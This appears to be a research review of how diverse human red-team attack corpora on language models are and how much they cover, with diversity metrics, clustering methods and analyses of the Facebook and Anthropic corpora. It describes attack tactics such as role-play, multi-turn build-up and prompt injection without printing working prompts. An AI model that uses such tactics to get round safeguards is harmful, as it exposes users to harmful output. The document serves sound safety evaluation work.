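# Diversity and coverage gaps in human-written red-team attacks on AI systems

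## Human red-teaming and what coverage means

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully, to find and fix its failures. A red-teamer types requests or holds whole conversations meant to draw out hate speech, dangerous instructions, private data or other output the developer wants to prevent. Developers and researchers record these attempts. Each recorded attempt is an attack, whether or not it succeeded, and a collection of attacks is a corpus. Coverage is how much of a stated range of harms, tactics or uses a corpus includes. It matters because developers use these corpora to train and evaluate models.

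*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces red-teaming from military scenario testing, which the US government made a formal practice during the Cold War, to computer security and then to AI.

### From dialogue safety to today's mixture

Human attacks on language systems became a research method in work on chatbot safety. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) recruited crowdworkers, people paid per task through online labour platforms, usually without checks on their expertise. The workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and offensive, would label safe. They earned a point in a game for each message that got through. The researchers then retrained the classifier on those messages and opened the next round.

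A year later, the target changed to chatbots. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers talk to a chatbot for 14 turns while trying to provoke unsafe replies, and collected 5,784 such dialogues. The largest chatbot in the study had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic gathered 38,961 attacks on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

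Other kinds of attacker had appeared by then. The red team for the image generator DALL·E 2 consisted of specialists chosen for their fields. Researchers had also begun to use language models as attackers, and one early system started from the Facebook dialogues of Xu and colleagues. Public competitions added volume. An organiser interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) described one that produced more than 2 million interactions, far too many for people to read.

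Most published red-teaming work now uses automated attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. The ratio is a poor guide to practice inside companies, because the review could draw only on public reports and its search terms included "automated red-teaming".

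Human red-teaming exercises vary widely. Some require no expertise, while others admit only licensed professionals or security practitioners. Participants have between thirty minutes and two weeks, and may be motivated by a fixed fee, prize money or an appeal to help make AI safer. Companies often assign the work to whoever is available. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China and found dedicated staff, outsourced teams who work for clients, and engineers who red-team alongside their ordinary duties. One outsourcing firm recruited especially aggressive users of AI systems to work alongside its professionals.

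### What one attack records, and its two uses

For each attack in the Anthropic corpus, the red-teamer first wrote a short description of how they meant to attack the model, then talked with it, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the interface offered two replies from the model, and the red-teamer picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. A separate model then scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers used the worst score to summarize the conversation.

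This record did not include the kind of harm each attack aimed at or the method it used, both of which matter for coverage. The researchers recovered some of this information afterwards by asking reviewers to tag about 3% of the corpus by topic. Most corpora need some labelling of this kind, and the labels depend on the judgement of whoever applies them. The reviewers in this study agreed only modestly even on which attacks had succeeded.

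Developers use attacks as training data and as evidence for comparing models. Ganguli and colleagues trained a scoring model on thousands of people's judgments about which of two replies was more harmful. They used it to pick the least harmful of 16 candidate replies and to reward a chatbot during further training. They also used the success ratings and harmlessness scores to compare models of different sizes and with different safeguards.

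The same corpus is often used for both training and testing. Xu and colleagues used 5,080 of their dialogues for training and 513 for tuning, and held out 191 for testing. Holding data out guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it doesn't help with harms that no worker thought to try, because those harms will be missing from both the training and test data.

### Three spaces that a corpus may cover

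A harm type is the kind of harm an attack aims at, such as hate speech, self-harm or privacy violations. A tactic is the method an attack uses to get the model to comply, such as role-play, in which the red-teamer asks the model to act as a malevolent character. The literature treats the two separately. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025), a survey of 129 papers, has one classification for risks and another for attack strategies. A model that refuses a plain request for dangerous information may answer the same request when it is disguised.

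The table below sorts an invented corpus of 10,000 attacks by harm type and tactic. The numbers are for illustration only.

| Harm type | Plain request | Leading question | Role-play | Build-up over several turns | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 4,100 | 1,500 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Harassment | 1,900 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence | 900 | 400 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Privacy | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
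| Self-harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 9 of the 30 combinations of harm type and tactic contain any attacks, and one combination holds 41% of the corpus. Counting harm types and tactics separately would make coverage look better, because four of the six harm types and four of the five tactics appear at least once. If the developer doubled the budget but kept the same people and instructions, most of the new attacks would probably fall into combinations that already contain attacks. Some of the empty combinations may be harmless because they make little sense or pose little danger, but the developer can only judge that after noticing they are empty.

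Coverage also depends on how finely the harms are divided. One classification that Lin and colleagues describe has 5 broad risk areas, 12 types beneath them and 61 specific harms beneath those. Five attacks, one in each broad area, would cover 100% of the top level and about 8% of the bottom level. Any coverage figure therefore needs to state which list it uses. No list is complete, either. Reviewers of the Anthropic corpus often had to use the tag "Other".

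Besides harms and tactics, coverage includes the situations in which people actually use the system: what the application does, who is using it, in which language, and whether the exchange is one question or a long conversation. These situations get the least attention. Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked only with single-turn prompts. The interviewees were mostly academic researchers, so the figure may not hold for companies, but Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in their interviews in China. Red-teamers there gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were protecting, and few drew on research about users.

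Differences between languages show why the omission matters. One of the practitioners described asking a model, in English and in Chinese, whether long hours on a phone would affect their eyesight. The English answer was a harsh, sarcastic warning, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged them to carry on. Red-teaming inherited a threat model built around a malicious user from its military and security past, and that threat model has no obvious place for a failure like this, where nobody was attacking the system.

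If the invented corpus above came entirely from one general-purpose chat window, and the developer also planned to sell the model for customer service, tutoring and medical advice, the grid would grow to 120 cells, of which the corpus would still fill 9.

### Diversity, severity and success

Diversity is how much the attacks in a corpus differ from one another. The main difference from coverage is that people can assess diversity without a list of harms. A thousand hate-speech attacks that differ in target group, tone and approach are diverse, but they all fall in one row of the grid. A corpus can also cover many harms with little diversity. A practitioner in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had worked with BeaverTails, which has more than 100 labelled harmful actions, and found that most of its sentences reworded the same actions. Four other practitioners warned that coverage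 without diversity leads to this kind of redundancy.

In practice, people conflate diversity with coverage. Several of the practitioners called a corpus diverse because it had samples in every category of the classification they had adopted. That describes coverage, and its reliability depends on the quality of the classification, which they rarely questioned.

Severity is how much damage the elicited output could do, which is separate from attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have produced the harmful behaviour. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that evaluators tend to mix. In their example, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car and adds that it is false. A program that looks only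 for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, though a human reader may well judge it harmless.

Measured attack success rates depend on the evaluator. When Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to the same replies from two models, success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while their own labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. An algorithm generated the attacks and one person labelled the replies, so the exact figures matter less than the spread.

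Success rate does not measure coverage. If the model in the invented example complied with 2% of the attacks in every filled cell, the corpus would yield a success rate of 2%, no matter how the model responded to requests for malicious code. Nor would the rate distinguish 200 crude insults from 200 usable recipes for violence. Yet it is the figure researchers publish most often. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported a success rate and 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

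### What a gap does to training

A system trained on narrow data can do well on similar data and badly elsewhere. Dinan and colleagues demonstrated this clearly in their 2019 classifier experiments. They collected messages that had fooled their classifier, and an equal number that crowdworkers wrote to be offensive without trying to fool it. The non-adversarial messages contained more swearing, while the adversarial ones used more negation, figurative language and world knowledge.

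The researchers measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A classifier trained on the ordinary messages scored 88.0 on new ordinary messages and 41.8 on adversarial ones. One trained on the adversarial messages scored about 4 points lower on the ordinary messages (83.7) and about 26 points higher on the adversarial ones (67.6).

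Part of that gap comes from the design. The adversarial messages were collected because earlier classifiers had missed them, and the original classifier scored zero on them by construction. The experiment also used a small classifier. A large chat model may carry caution learned in one area into another, but how far it does so would have to be tested separately. Still, the result gives developers reason to doubt that safety training automatically extends to areas the corpus doesn't cover. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged one such area in their own work. Their models had been trained partly on Python code, but no red-teamer had asked for a malicious program.

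### What a gap does to a test

A corpus used as a test can give false reassurance. Anthropic's researchers studied a simple safeguard, showing the model 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In their earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts, this had reduced toxic output, especially in large models. When Ganguli and colleagues let people attack the same kind of model in live conversation, they found no discernible difference between the model with the safeguard and the one without it. They suggested, but did not claim to have shown, that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than human dialogue.

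Success rates are also unreliable for categories that contain few behaviours. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, breaks down a standard test called HarmBench into 103 target behaviours under harm and misuse, 14 under physical harm and 11 under mental harm. Many of the finer subcategories contain between one and five. In a subcategory of five, a single behaviour for which attacks always succeed raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and a rate of zero may mean only that the test's designers happened to pick five behaviours that the model handles well.

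A cell with no attacks has no rate to report, though a reader who sees a low overall figure may assume one. Feffer and colleagues argue that coverage is largely a design decision, because the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its instructions never named. Their experiments used automated attackers, but the point applies equally to human ones. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone at a large social media platform whose team of four divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. If that team finds no failures, the result applies only to those keywords.

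## How diversity and coverage are measured

Researchers can measure a corpus by sorting the attacks into types and counting how many fall into each, which requires a list of types. They can also compare the texts of the attacks with one another, which doesn't require a list but produces numbers that are harder to interpret. For this reason, *SynAE* (2026), a framework for checking synthetic test data, includes both kinds of measure.

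In an invented corpus of 100 attacks, 60 target hate speech, 25 harassment, 10 violence and 5 privacy. None target self-harm, the fifth harm type on the developer's list.

### Counting attacks by type

The simplest measure is the share of types that the corpus touches:

coverage = types with at least one attack ÷ types on the list

Coverage here is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. The formula gives the 5 privacy attacks the same weight as the 60 hate-speech attacks, and a single privacy attack would have given the same score.

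Researchers differ over what counts as covering an attack type. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count a type only if at least one attack scores above a harm threshold. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads), likewise counts a tactic only if it succeeds. Under this rule, a thousand self-harm attacks that the model refused add nothing to coverage. Measured coverage therefore depends on the model as well as the red-teamers, and it can change when the developer updates the model. Counting attempts is better for a developer who wants to know what people tried.

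Size alone also tends to make a larger corpus include more types, so *AutoPI* compares attackers at equal numbers of successes. Comparisons between human corpora need the same precaution. A later section covers the different statistics needed to estimate how many types nobody has tried yet.

Shannon entropy takes account of how the attacks spread across the types. If pᵢ is the share of attacks in type i, then

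H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Empty types contribute nothing to the sum. For the invented corpus, the other four terms are 0.306, 0.347, 0.230 and 0.150, giving an entropy of 1.033. Entropy is zero when every attack falls into one type. With five types, it is highest, at ln 5 (about 1.609), when each type has a fifth of the attacks.

An entropy of 1.033 is hard to interpret, so researchers usually convert it to an effective number of types by taking its exponential. Here e^1.033 = 2.8, so the corpus is as varied as one spread evenly over 2.8 types. Evenness is the entropy divided by its maximum, here 1.033 ÷ 1.609 = 0.64, where 1 means a perfectly even spread. A developer could truthfully report that this corpus includes attacks from 80% of the harm types, even though it is only as varied as an even spread over fewer than three.

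Simpson's index is the chance that two attacks drawn at random belong to different types:

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

For the invented corpus, D is 1 − (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.565. The highest possible value with five types is 0.8.

The table compares the invented corpus with three others of the same size.

| Attacks per type | Share touched | Effective number | Evenness | Simpson's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
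| 60, 25, 10, 5, 0 | 80% | 2.8 | 0.64 | 0.565 |
| 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.078 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.500 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.800 |

The corpus with one attack in each of four types has the highest possible share touched but almost no variety. The corpus split between two types leaves three types empty, yet its score of 0.500 on Simpson's index is not far below the invented corpus's, though its evenness is clearly lower. *ASPIRE* (2026), a study of automated prompt injection, reports both Simpson's index and evenness because of such cases. A few attacks on rare types barely raise Simpson's index, and a corpus that covers only a few types evenly scores lower on evenness.

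Neither evenness nor Simpson's index shows which harm types are empty. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) applied both to the success rates of automated attacks across 11 harm types and got an evenness of 0.95 and a Simpson's index of 0.90, even though no attack succeeded in one type, child sexual exploitation. Ten equally filled types and one empty one would give 0.96 and 0.90, so scores this high don't rule out an empty type. Publishing the counts for each type alongside the index would show these gaps and takes little extra work.

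These scores also miss empty combinations like those in the earlier grid of harm types and tactics. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a comparison of prompt-injection benchmarks, therefore takes yes-or-no properties in pairs and checks whether the benchmarks contain all four possible combinations of each pair. Together the benchmarks cover the individual properties broadly but contain only some of the pairwise combinations. Large benchmarks do not necessarily have broad coverage. Checking pairs is a practical compromise because nine yes-or-no properties produce 512 full combinations but only 144 pairwise ones.

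### How the list of types shapes the result

Changing the list of attack types can change the scores even when the attacks stay the same. Suppose the developer adds malicious code as a sixth type, and no attack has targeted it. The share touched falls from 80% to 67% and evenness from 0.64 to 0.58, while the effective number and Simpson's index do not change. If the developer instead merges hate speech and harassment, the effective number falls from 2.8 to 1.7.

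A harm or situation of use that is missing from the list cannot lower any of these scores. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 of them (78.5%) were exclusively in English. Any of these English-only datasets could get a full score if the list sorted attacks only by harm.

Measured coverage also depends on how entries are weighted. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) audited three benchmarks of attacks on language models against a detailed classification. The benchmarks cover about 80% of the classification if each of its most specific entries counts equally. But 74% of those entries fall under one category, bypassing safety training, mostly because researchers have studied it the most. Categories such as service disruption have few entries because they are understudied, so a low count doesn't show that they are less dangerous.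 The paper therefore favors counting broad categories equally, although a broad category can then count as covered when the benchmarks test only a small part of it.

Coverage scores can also be circular. *AutoPI* generates attacks from a classification and measures their coverage with the same classification, so a high score could partly reflect how the system built the attacks. As a check, the study also measures diversity without a classification. The same problem arises in human red-teaming when instructions assign harm types from a list and the developer later measures coverage against that list. Labelling each attack by its content, rather than by the harm type assigned, removes part of the circularity.

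Filtering can introduce the problem earlier, by removing attacks before anyone measures coverage. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in existing datasets, then kept only those whose replies another safety classifier, Llama Guard, labelled harmful. This excluded any attack that either tool missed.

### Comparing the words

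Self-BLEU measures how much wording the attacks share. BLEU, which researchers developed for scoring machine translation, counts the short word sequences that one text has in common with others. Self-BLEU compares each attack with the rest of the corpus and averages the results:

self-BLEU = (1/n) Σ BLEU(attack i, all the other attacks)

A low self-BLEU score means that the attacks share few phrases. Researchers calculate the score in different ways, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used it to compare questions written by crowdworkers with questions written by a model. They took each question's highest overlap with any of 1,000 sampled questions instead of an average over all questions. Some researchers reverse the scale so that higher means more diverse.

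Rewording can also make text look more diverse under self-BLEU. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) compare two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a walk in the park. One set describes different situations, including a walk without the dog, while the other mostly rearranges a single statement. On a reversed self-BLEU scale, where higher means more diverse, the rearranged set scored 0.593 and the varied set 0.486. On the Vendi score, described below, the varied set correctly ranked higher, with 2.689 against 1.916 for the rearranged set.

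Self-BLEU can also understate diversity. Twenty hateful requests that differ only in the group they target share nearly all their words, so they score as redundant, though a developer may want to test all twenty groups. Because variety in wording can differ from variety in subject, *RedTopic* (2025) measures the variety of harmful topics separately. It reports that two automated attack methods produced prompts that varied considerably in words and sentences but kept repeating the same topics.

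### Comparing the meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The usual distance between two attacks is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for unrelated ones. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), a study of ideas generated by models, writes the mean over all pairs as

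mean distance = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × Σ distance(i, j), summed over every pair

Corpora with different structures can have the same mean pairwise distance. If 100 attacks consist of 50 copies of one request and 50 copies of an unrelated one, about half of the pairs are 0 apart and the rest are 1 apart, which gives a mean of about 0.505. A set of 100 different attacks, each about 0.505 from every other, has the same mean.

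The Vendi score separates these two cases. Friedman and Dieng, who proposed it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), designed it to give the effective number of distinct items in a collection. An analyst first fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair of attacks and divides it by n. The next step is to calculate the table's eigenvalues, a set of numbers λ that add up to one and show how much of the corpus lies along each independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

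Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The 50-and-50 corpus has a Vendi score of 2, and the corpus of 100 moderately different attacks has a score of about 20.

This is the same formula as the effective number of types, with eigenvalues in place of shares. If the attacks within each type of the first invented corpus were identical, and the types had nothing in common, the score would again be 2.8. Real attacks are only partly alike, and the score accounts for that without anyone having to sort them into types.

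*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the order, which controls how much common items dominate the score. For the invented corpus under the same assumption, the score is 3.3 at order 0.5, 2.8 at order 1 and 1.7 at infinite order, where only the largest share counts. The paper recommends low orders (0.1 to 0.5) for diversity, because they respond more to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order makes more sense for finding neglected harms.

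All embedding measures depend on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software tool for these measures, reports that 826 human-written essays had a Vendi score of 89.0 with embeddings that represent meaning and 3.3 with embeddings that represent writing style. Both figures are valid, but they measure different kinds of diversity. Rankings vary less than absolute values across embedding models. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used five embedding models to rank several ways of generating ideas, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from its main model. The test covered one kind of task, and all five models represented meaning.

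A high score does not prove coverage, or even that the texts come from many sources. In another *emb-diversity* test, 1,000 short passages from YouTube alone scored 193, while an equally large mixture of news, research abstracts and GitHub text scored 179.

### Finding clusters in an unlabelled corpus

When a corpus has no labels, researchers usually look for attack types by embedding the attacks, projecting the embeddings onto a plane, clustering nearby points and naming each cluster.

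The analyst first chooses whether to embed only the red-teamer's messages or the whole conversation. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming method built on generated instructions, embedded whole dialogues. These include the model's replies, which can be longer than the attacks and differ from them in style. Refusals look alike whatever the request was, so attacks on two different harms may be embedded close together because the model declined both. The same attack sent to two models may be embedded far apart. When corpora from different models are compared, a difference between the models can therefore look like a difference between the red-teamers. Embedding only the red-teamer's messages avoids this but loses context in long conversations.

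Long attacks are also harder to measure because most embedding models cut off text beyond a length limit. In an attack that builds up over several turns, the harmful request may come in the part the model never processes. The *emb-diversity* tool can split long texts into pieces and average the embeddings, though averaging may dilute one harmful turn in an otherwise ordinary conversation.

Researchers commonly map attacks with UMAP, an algorithm that reduces the hundreds of numbers representing each attack to two while trying to keep similar attacks close together. Ganguli and colleagues published a UMAP map of their attacks and marked themes on it by hand. Such maps are useful for browsing, but the gaps between distant groups and the area a group occupies don't reliably show how much the attacks differ. Clustering the points on the map instead of the original embeddings carries these distortions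 into the counts.

The most consequential choice is how to cluster the attacks. A common method, k-means, assigns each attack to the nearest of k centres, where the analyst sets k, then moves each centre to the mean of its group and repeats until the groups stop changing. Ward's method starts with each attack in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters, until it reaches a stopping point the analyst has chosen. Other methods group attacks in dense areas and leave scattered ones unassigned.

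Different clustering choices give very different pictures of the same data. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (2024) applied k-means to prompts from the Anthropic corpus, tried 1 to 10 clusters, and chose 4 because adding more brought little improvement. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) ran the topic-finding program BERTopic on transcripts of the whole corpus and got 38 topics. The first study embedded prompts and the second full transcripts, but neither number should be taken as the number of harm types in the corpus. *STAR* settled on 20 clusters so that people could inspect them by hand. Perez and colleagues chose 100 for about 18,000 questions that had drawn offensive replies. When analysts apply the entropy formula to cluster sizes, the effective number can't exceed the number of clusters, so their choice of how many clusters to use limits the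 measured diversity.

BERTopic also left 11,365 of the Anthropic transcripts, 29% of the corpus, outside every topic. Dropping these outliers removes the attacks that resemble few others, which may include the only attempts at a neglected harm. Counting each one as its own type would inflate the number of attack types. Either way, an analyst needs to read a sample of them.

Finally, a person or a language model reads examples from each cluster and names it. A short name tends to describe the majority. If a cluster of 300 violent requests includes four about self-harm, its label will probably be "violence", and self-harm will be missing from the published list although red-teamers did try it. Clusters also tend to follow subject matter, so a plain request and a role-play about the same crime may end up in the same cluster. Finding gaps in tactics therefore requires separate labels for tactics.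 *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that making automated attacks more varied in embedding space does not necessarily make their tactics or harm types more varied.

### Near-copies

Removing exact duplicates leaves in attacks that differ only by an adjective or an opening phrase. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compared the prompts within each of several safety datasets and found that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Testing on such data partly repeats the same questions, so a model that handles one version well gets credit for all of them.

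There is no generally accepted similarity threshold for treating two requests as near-identical. A low threshold would merge requests that share a template but aim at different harms, while a high one would count paraphrases as distinct. To address this, the study ran the same check on GSM8K, a set of math problems, after cutting it to the size of each safety dataset, and found far more duplication in the safety datasets.

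Near-copies also spread between corpora. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. Two of the practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had used AdvBench to develop new datasets or attack methods. Anyone pooling several corpora to widen coverage should first check how much they overlap.

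### Tests of the measures against one another

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) found that people judged the diversity of content substantially better than automatic measures did. Newer studies compare more measures, including embedding-based ones.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested 12 diversity measures on sets of everyday sentences, some of which they had spoiled by shuffling words or adding nonsense. Word-overlap measures were reliable on well-written sets but often gave high scores to the spoiled ones. Embedding measures were reliable on both. They judged the measures against a language model's ratings, which agreed with human judgements 80.6% of the time on a sample. Small differences between measures therefore deserve little weight. Crowdworkers' red-team attacks include typing errors and fragments, so word-overlap measures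 may overstate their diversity.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how well 21 embedding measures capture how many kinds of item a collection has, how balanced the kinds are and how far apart they lie. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives. Graph entropy did best overall. It calculates how evenly each item's distances to the others are spread and adds up the results.

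Graph entropy can be awkward to use, however. When the *emb-diversity* team mixed more kinds of text into a fixed sample of 1,000 passages, the Vendi score rose at every step, from 90 to 203. Graph entropy dipped slightly at the first step and changed by less than 0.1% overall, which a developer would struggle to explain. One of the nine researchers who tried the tool complained that its documentation gave little help in deciding whether a difference was meaningful, and the team then added guidance. For a corpus of attacks, the Vendi score is probably the more practical choice, with graph entropy as a check.

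In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi score agreed with the majority of human judges 87% of the time on which sets of proposals were more diverse, more often than two other automatic measures did. But measures that give the same ranking can still differ on the size of a gap. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from a model, and the gap was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large on one embedding measure as on measures based on categories. The study relied on categories for its main conclusions and used embeddings to check the broad pattern, since embeddings can fail to separate wording from meaning.

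These tests used ordinary text, and the measures may be less reliable on attacks. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) compared DCScore, an embedding measure, with the judgements of three people. The two generally agreed well, but less so when many texts began with the same content. The judges ignored the shared opening, while DCScore took the whole text into account. Red-teamers who paste the same role-play introduction in front of very different requests would produce this kind of corpus, and DCScore would understate its diversity.

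## What crowdworkers attack when left to choose

Under open-ended instructions, red-teamers try to make a model misbehave and choose the harm and tactic themselves. Researchers at Facebook and Anthropic collected three public corpora of crowdworkers' attacks in roughly this way. In all three, prejudice and insults are among the most common subjects.

### Offensive speech in the early dialogue corpora

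Workers who wrote messages for Dinan and colleagues attacked a classifier of offensive language, so they could expose only one kind of failure, but they could choose whom to offend and how. To avoid imposing their own categories, the researchers told workers that a message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. The corpus has 3,000 standalone adversarial messages and 3,000 written as replies in a conversation. For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 "standard" messages, which had to be offensive but did not need to fool the classifier.

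Annotators sorted 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round by type of offence. Bullying made up 60% of the standard messages and 28% of the adversarial ones. The share aimed at a protected group rose from 16% to 25%, sexual content from 8% to 14% and violence from 10% to 15%. With so few messages, only the fall in bullying is clearly larger than chance would produce.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that workers tried fewer insults when they had a classifier to beat. The adversarial corpus included only messages that the classifier missed, and a classifier trained on personal attacks from Wikipedia's discussion pages would have caught many of the plainer insults. The standard messages, most of which were bullying, are therefore the better guide to what people first think of when researchers ask them to be offensive.

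The researchers are also partly responsible for the range of subjects. When collecting the stand-alone adversarial messages, they gave workers a topic half the time to get more varied messages. The topics came from a list of 1,365 that included commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, analysed the 5,784 Facebook chatbot dialogues in more detail. The instructions guided workers towards four kinds of offence: hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and other offensive language. Dangerous advice and privacy violations had no category of their own. Other workers labelled the messages sent to the chatbots, and they found hate speech and "other" offensive language more often than personal attacks and profanity. The researchers noted that people can express the two most common kinds more implicitly.

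These labels describe what the worker wrote, which may differ from the harm the worker wanted from the chatbot. A polite question can be an attempt to draw out a racist answer. In 952 of the dialogues, about one in six, the worker sent no offensive message, so the four categories can't be used to tell what harm those workers wanted. The labellers also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

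Partway through the project, the researchers began telling workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity, but didn't assign anyone a harm type. After adjusting for the worker's experience and the chatbot, they estimated that the odds of a worker's message being offensive fell by about 30%. The estimated odds of an unsafe reply doubled when the workers judged the replies, but rose only about 20% when independent raters did. The change therefore made the attacks subtler and probably a little more effective.

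The workers also partly selected themselves. Those who drew more offensive replies from the chatbot in their first task were more likely to return, which tilts the corpus towards the habits of people who succeeded early. All the workers were English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues warned that this narrow viewpoint would not be enough for other languages and places. They added that they might also have missed offence to minority groups, because they decided what counted as offensive by majority judgement.

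### How Anthropic collected its corpus

Ganguli and colleagues collected their 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. The red-teamers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, another online labour platform. About 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks.

Workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers gave them a short list of example topics but made no topic compulsory. They asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and they encouraged workers to attack only within their own tolerance for upsetting material.

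That last choice protected the workers, who mostly reported enjoying the task. It probably also affected coverage, since workers who found child abuse or suicide distressing to write about could pick another topic. The wording of the task may have affected coverage too, because it emphasised what the assistant would say over what a user could do with its answer.

Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The researchers estimated that crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 and that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times higher.

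The researchers assigned workers at random to one of twelve models and didn't tell them which one they had. The models came in three sizes, each with four levels of safeguard:

- a plain model, given one example conversation so that it would behave like an assistant
- a prompted model, shown 14 examples of harmless conduct
- a model with rejection sampling, which generates 16 replies and keeps the least harmful
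- a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce replies that people judge harmless and helpful

Random assignment makes the models easier to compare, because no model should have systematically faced more skilled or more malicious red-teamers. The number of attacks still differed between models, as this table shows.

| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning |
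|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received 46% of all attacks because the researchers needed those conversations to train the model that scores harmlessness. Averages over the whole corpus therefore mostly reflect how people attacked the largest prompted model and a few others.

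### The harms that reviewers tagged

To find out what kinds of harm people had aimed at, the researchers randomly sampled 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest model trained by reinforcement learning. Three reviewers read each attack and could give it up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers compiled the tags from published classifications of harms, industry content-moderation guidelines and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations in the corpus.

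The five commonest tags were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were less common. Reviewers also often chose "Other", which the researchers called prevalent.

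The top five tags overlap considerably. Different reviewers could reasonably tag a request for a racist insult as discrimination, hate speech or bullying, so one kind of attack can raise several counts. The ranking therefore probably makes the attacks look more varied than they were.

Attacks tagged as non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded more often than attacks under the other four leading tags. The researchers suggested that such requests may be subtler. If so, people spent much of their effort on harms that the models handled comparatively well. Similarly, elsewhere in the corpus, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to work better than attempts to elicit offensive language.

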